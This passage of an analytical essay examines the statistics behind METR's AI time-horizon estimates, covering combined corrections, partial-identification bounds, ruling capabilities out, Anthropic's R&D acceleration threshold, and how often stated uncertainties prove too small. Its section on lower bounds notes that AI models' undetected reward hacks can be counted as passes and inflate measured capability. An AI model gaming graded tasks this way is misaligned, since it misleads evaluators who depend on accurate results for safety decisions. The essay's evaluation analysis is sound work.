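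### Why the corrections can't simply be combined

With a list of corrections and their sizes, it is tempting to apply them one after another. Barry's results for Opus 4.6 show how misleading this can be. The middle column multiplies the separate effects together, and the last column has the result when Barry made the changes in the same calculation:

| Changes to METR's method | Separate effects multiplied | Changes made together |
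|---|---|---|
| Shared slope, noise correction | 5.3 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Private tasks only, noise correction | 4.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| All three | 3.2 hours | 5.6 hours |

The shared slope and the noise correction largely fix the same problem, so multiplying their effects counts one error twice. This overlap is why the different curves nearly agreed after Barry corrected for noise.

Two corrections can also reinforce each other, so a list of their separate effects doesn't give a worst case. The only safe way to find the joint effect is to rerun the calculation with all the corrections applied.

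Barry says that reasonable choices "generally" leave the estimates inside METR's intervals, and the central results do stay inside them when only one choice is changed. But three defensible changes together (using only the private tasks, adding a reliability ceiling and correcting for noise) give Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below its published interval, which starts at 5.3 hours (5 hours 18 minutes).

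### Bounds that don't depend on a curve

In 1990, the economist Charles Manski asked which answers remain possible when data are missing, instead of choosing an assumption that gives a single answer.

Suppose 80% of people reply to a survey, and 60% of those who reply say yes. The known yeses are then 48% of everyone. If all the people who didn't reply would have said no, the true share is 48%, and if they would all have said yes, it is 68%. *Optimizing Patient Placement in Normal Care Units* (2026), a hospital study, uses the same calculation for a yes-or-no medical outcome. With an observed share m and a success rate q among the observed cases, the bounds are

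mq and mq + (1 − m)

The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the data are compatible with more than one value, however many observations there are. It notes that Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

The bounds are too wide to be useful for tasks longer than any in the suite. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) explains, for a similar problem, that where there are no data, the only bounds are the limits of the outcome itself unless the analyst makes further assumptions. Without such assumptions, a model's success rate on 300-hour tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

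*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, describes how assuming that a response moves in only one direction can give informative bounds even for conditions with no observations. For time horizons, the corresponding assumption, which is fairly weak, is that success never rises with task length.

Let p(t) be the model's true success rate on tasks of length t, and suppose it passes more than half of the tasks of length T. For every shorter length t,

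p(t) ≥ p(T) > 1/2

so success can't fall to one half anywhere below T. The time horizon h is therefore at least T. If the model passes less than half of the tasks at some greater length U, the same reasoning shows that h is at most U.

Suppose the suite has no tasks longer than T, and take two success curves that are identical up to T. One drops to zero just beyond T, so its time horizon is T. The other stays at p(T) for all longer tasks, so its time horizon is infinite. Both satisfy the assumption and predict the same results on every task in the suite. METR could not learn which curve is right by adding more tasks of length T or less, so the results give a lower bound on the time horizon but no upper bound.

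An upper bound requires an assumption about how fast success falls beyond T. If the slope there is always at least b, and the model passes a share P of the tasks of length T, then

h ≤ T × (P/(1 − P))^(1/b)

The survey recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the range. Here is the result for a model that passes 75% of 16-hour tasks, in a suite with nothing longer:

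| Assumption about longer tasks | Possible 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Success never rises with length | 16 hours or more |
| Slope is at least 0.3 | 16 to 620 hours |
| Slope is at least 0.6 | 16 to 100 hours |
| Slope is at least 1 | 16 to 48 hours |

All the information about the upper end comes from the assumed slope. The slope on shorter tasks is only a rough guide, since Nguyen and Fithian found an almost flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A similar stretch beyond 16 hours would invalidate all three upper bounds in the table. Longer tasks that the model fails, such as those METR added in TH2, can replace the assumption with evidence, until a model passes most of those too.

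### What could break the lower bound

The lower bound doesn't require a curve, but it depends on the true success rate, which METR can only estimate from a few tasks. Under the same assumption that success never rises with task length, the average success rate on all tasks of eight hours or more can't be higher than the rate at exactly eight hours. METR can therefore pool all 31 of its long tasks to test whether a model's time horizon is at least eight hours.

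A model that attempts each of 31 independent tasks once would have to pass at least 21. A model with a true success rate of 50% would do this only 3.5% of the time. The real requirement is stricter because some of METR's tasks belong to the same family.

Reward hacks can easily invalidate such a result. If six of the 21 passes were hacks that the reviewers missed, the model really passed 15 of 31, less than half. Even one undetected hack would leave 20 passes, and a model with a 50% success rate gets at least that many 7.5% of the time.

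Overestimated task lengths cause the same kind of problem. Suppose 11 of the 31 tasks really take people two or three hours, and the model passes all 11. It would then have passed only 10 of the 20 tasks that are really long. Only five of the 31 tasks have measured human times, so 11 wrong estimates would not be extraordinary, although Barry's test with all times capped at eight hours is somewhat reassuring.

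A lower bound from one set of tasks is also weak evidence of how a model will perform on other work. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, while METR's original suite put it at about two hours for software. The January note warns that developers can turn any automatically graded task into training material, so such tasks will tend to overstate what models do elsewhere unless the evaluator makes them more realistic than the developers' own tasks.

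The assumption about task length is doubtful for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time humans took hardly predicted success on video-understanding tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between models' success on freelance software jobs and what the jobs paid, although pay should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. Kwa still doesn't know why. Length and success are strongly related on METR's own software tasks, so the lower bound is much safer there than in general.

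### What it takes to rule a capability out

Someone deciding whether a model is useful for a job mainly needs a lower bound on its abilities. A safety decision that depends on what a model can't do needs an upper bound, which METR can no longer estimate reliably when a model passes its longest tasks. The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR could not use it to rule out a 50% chance of the model completing a 40-hour project.

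A 50% success rate is also too high a threshold if a dangerous task only has to succeed once. With a 12-hour time horizon and a slope of 0.6, a model would have an expected success rate of 10% on tasks of about 470 hours, or almost three months of full-time work. Those tasks are far longer than any in TH1.1, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the curve.

To show directly that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time on tasks of a given length, an evaluator needs 29 independent tasks of that length and a failure on every one (a model with a 10% success rate would fail all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, just under 5%). If the success rate never rises with task length, the result also applies to all longer tasks. The failures must reflect the model's ability, though, because running out of tokens or having a poor scaffold can make a model look incapable, just as a reward hack can make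 it look capable.

The direction of an error matters more here than its size. Most of the corrections in the March note would lower the strongest models' 50% time horizons, so leaving them out is cautious when arguing that a model can't do something, but not when arguing that it can. Counting failed human attempts would raise the time horizons, so leaving out that correction is cautious only when arguing that a model can do something.

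Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 made a ruling-out argument. It concluded that Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development in any domain. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

A second case concerns a rate of progress instead of a time horizon. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic said in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

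After eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

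The confidence interval leaves out much of this disagreement. Some alternative analyses put the central estimate well below 1.5, and each of those estimates has its own sampling error. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of two, so it cannot show whether Anthropic is above or below that threshold. The outcome therefore depends on whether Anthropic must prove that it is below the threshold or a critic must prove that Anthropic has crossed it. Cotra reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relies on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

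Risk can sometimes be judged without an upper bound on capability. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Errors that nobody has found yet

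No calculation can put a limit on a mistake of unknown kind. The best available evidence about such mistakes is how often stated uncertainties have turned out too small. In 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff found that this had happened often with the fundamental constants of physics.

*The 1986 CODATA Recommended Values Of the Fundamental Physical Constants* gives an example from the same year. CODATA is the international committee that publishes standard values for these constants. Its 1986 values were about ten times as precise as those of 1973, so they show how far off the old ones had been (in parts per million):

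| Constant | Uncertainty stated in 1973 | Change by 1986 | Change ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse fine-structure constant | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Proton–electron mass ratio | 0.38 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Charge of the electron | 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Faraday constant | 2.8 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| Planck constant | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.8 |
| Avogadro constant | 5.1 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Josephson frequency–voltage ratio | 2.6 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
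| Mass of the electron | 5.1 | 15.8 | 3.1 |

If the stated uncertainties had been right and the errors normally distributed, a change of at least 2.6 times the uncertainty would happen about 1% of the time. Six of the eight constants changed by that much. But the committee traced the large changes to a single quantity, used to convert laboratory voltages to standard units, which had changed by 7.8 parts per million.

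A shared error in METR's human times would shift every time horizon. Agreement between the models' results would not reveal it, just as agreement between the 1973 constants did not reveal their shared error.

*Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants*, a follow-up four and a half years later, reports that the 1986 value of the Rydberg constant was off by 2.8 times its stated uncertainty. The value of the gas constant had changed by only 0.6 times its uncertainty, so not every stated range was too narrow.

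*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. If errors were normally distributed, two measurements should disagree by five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times as often, or about once in 17 comparisons. The disagreements often nearly followed a Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed shape that Barry tried for the success curve. If errors followed a Cauchy distribution of the same scale, a nominal 95% interval would miss the true value about 30% of the time.

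For Opus 4.6, however, fixing the penalty on the slope, trying other curves, correcting for noise, capping the longest human times and removing the public tasks each gave a central estimate inside METR's interval. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders have had a fair chance to find mistakes. The largest confirmed calculation mistake so far changed recent 50% time horizons by no more than 20%.

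This is still weak evidence about the remaining errors. All five corrections fell inside the interval, but by the same arithmetic as for five long tasks, that result is compatible with a 45% chance that the next one will fall outside, and the five are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also put some GPT-4-era models outside METR's intervals.

The reanalyses also share most of their inputs. Anyone who downloads METR's results can fit a different curve, but an undetected reward hack is recorded as a pass in everyone's copy. METR keeps 194 of the 228 tasks private, for good reasons, so outsiders can't check those tasks for faulty scoring. Moss warned that the ranges in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* were too narrow because the analysis lacked the raw data needed to estimate the uncertainty in the human times.

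So many corrections have stayed within METR's intervals mainly because sampling error makes the intervals wide. On a logarithmic scale, the total of several independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. If sampling error is a factor of two in each direction and some unknown error is a factor of 1.5, the total is a factor of about 2.2, so an interval that omits the unknown error is only slightly too narrow. With four times as many independent tasks, the interval would narrow to a factor of 1.4, but the total error would be a factor of 1.7. Adding tasks would make METR's estimates more accurate, but correcting an undiscovered error would then be more likely to move an estimate outside its interval.
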